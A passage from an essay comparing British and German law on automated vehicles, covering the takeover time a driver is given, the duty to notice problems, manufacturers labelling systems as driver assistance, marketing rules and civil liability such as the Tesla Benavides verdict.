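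Germany has the opposite problem, because its 2017 law requires "sufficient" time for a takeover but gives no number. While the law was still a bill, vzbv's *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), a statement by the federation of consumer organisations, objected that the bill did not define when a takeover request was early enough. A paper from the Deutscher Bundestag also criticised the bill for largely ignoring consumers' interests.

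This vagueness is defensible, because a fixed deadline takes no account of why a person was late. Under the vaguer standard, someone who responds as quickly as could be expected has not delayed culpably, even if slower than average. But the German driver can't know in advance how quickly a court will expect a response, and in a civil case he or she is initially presumed to be at fault. The British user at least knows when the immunity ends, provided that the car makes this clear.

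The German duty to notice obvious problems raises a similar difficulty. A driver watching a film will probably notice thick fog but may not notice that the lane markings have faded. If courts expected drivers to notice the markings, drivers would in effect have to supervise the car, and the permission to look away would be of little use.

### Driver assistance on paper

A manufacturer can avoid most of these rules by never claiming that its car drives itself. The British immunity applies only to authorised features, and the German permission to look away excludes driver assistance. A company could build a system that does nearly all the driving, call it driver assistance and leave the responsibility with the user. Mercedes-Benz and BMW gave commercial reasons for abandoning Level 3, and there is no evidence that they did it to escape liability. But a customer who gets a Level 2 system instead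 has to supervise the car again.

Marketing rules partly solve this problem. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lists restrictions on how companies may advertise automated and other vehicles, and Carrilho notes that the Act creates offences for misleadingly presenting driver assistance as self-driving. These rules would make it harder for a company to sell a car as self-driving and then treat the customer as its supervisor after a crash. But they don't address a company that labels its system honestly while knowing that customers will stop watching anyway. Britain would also need rules on how well the car monitors the driver's attention.

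The law firm Pinsent Masons reports a concern that German manufacturers of automated cars could fill the system description with disclaimers to limit their liability. It points out that the car must warn the driver about any use that contradicts the description. A manufacturer that listed many exclusions would therefore have to build a car that could detect every excluded use. A car that could not do so would, strictly speaking, no longer qualify as automated.

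Labels also don't determine liability in civil cases. Tesla told its customers that they had to supervise Autopilot, but the jury in *Benavides* still assigned the company a third of the fault. The risk of such verdicts is some deterrent against using the word "assistance" to avoid responsibility, but it depends on victims who can afford to sue and a company that doesn't settle. It also does little for a user who faces a criminal charge, because a criminal jury cannot assign part of the user's guilt to the manufacturer.
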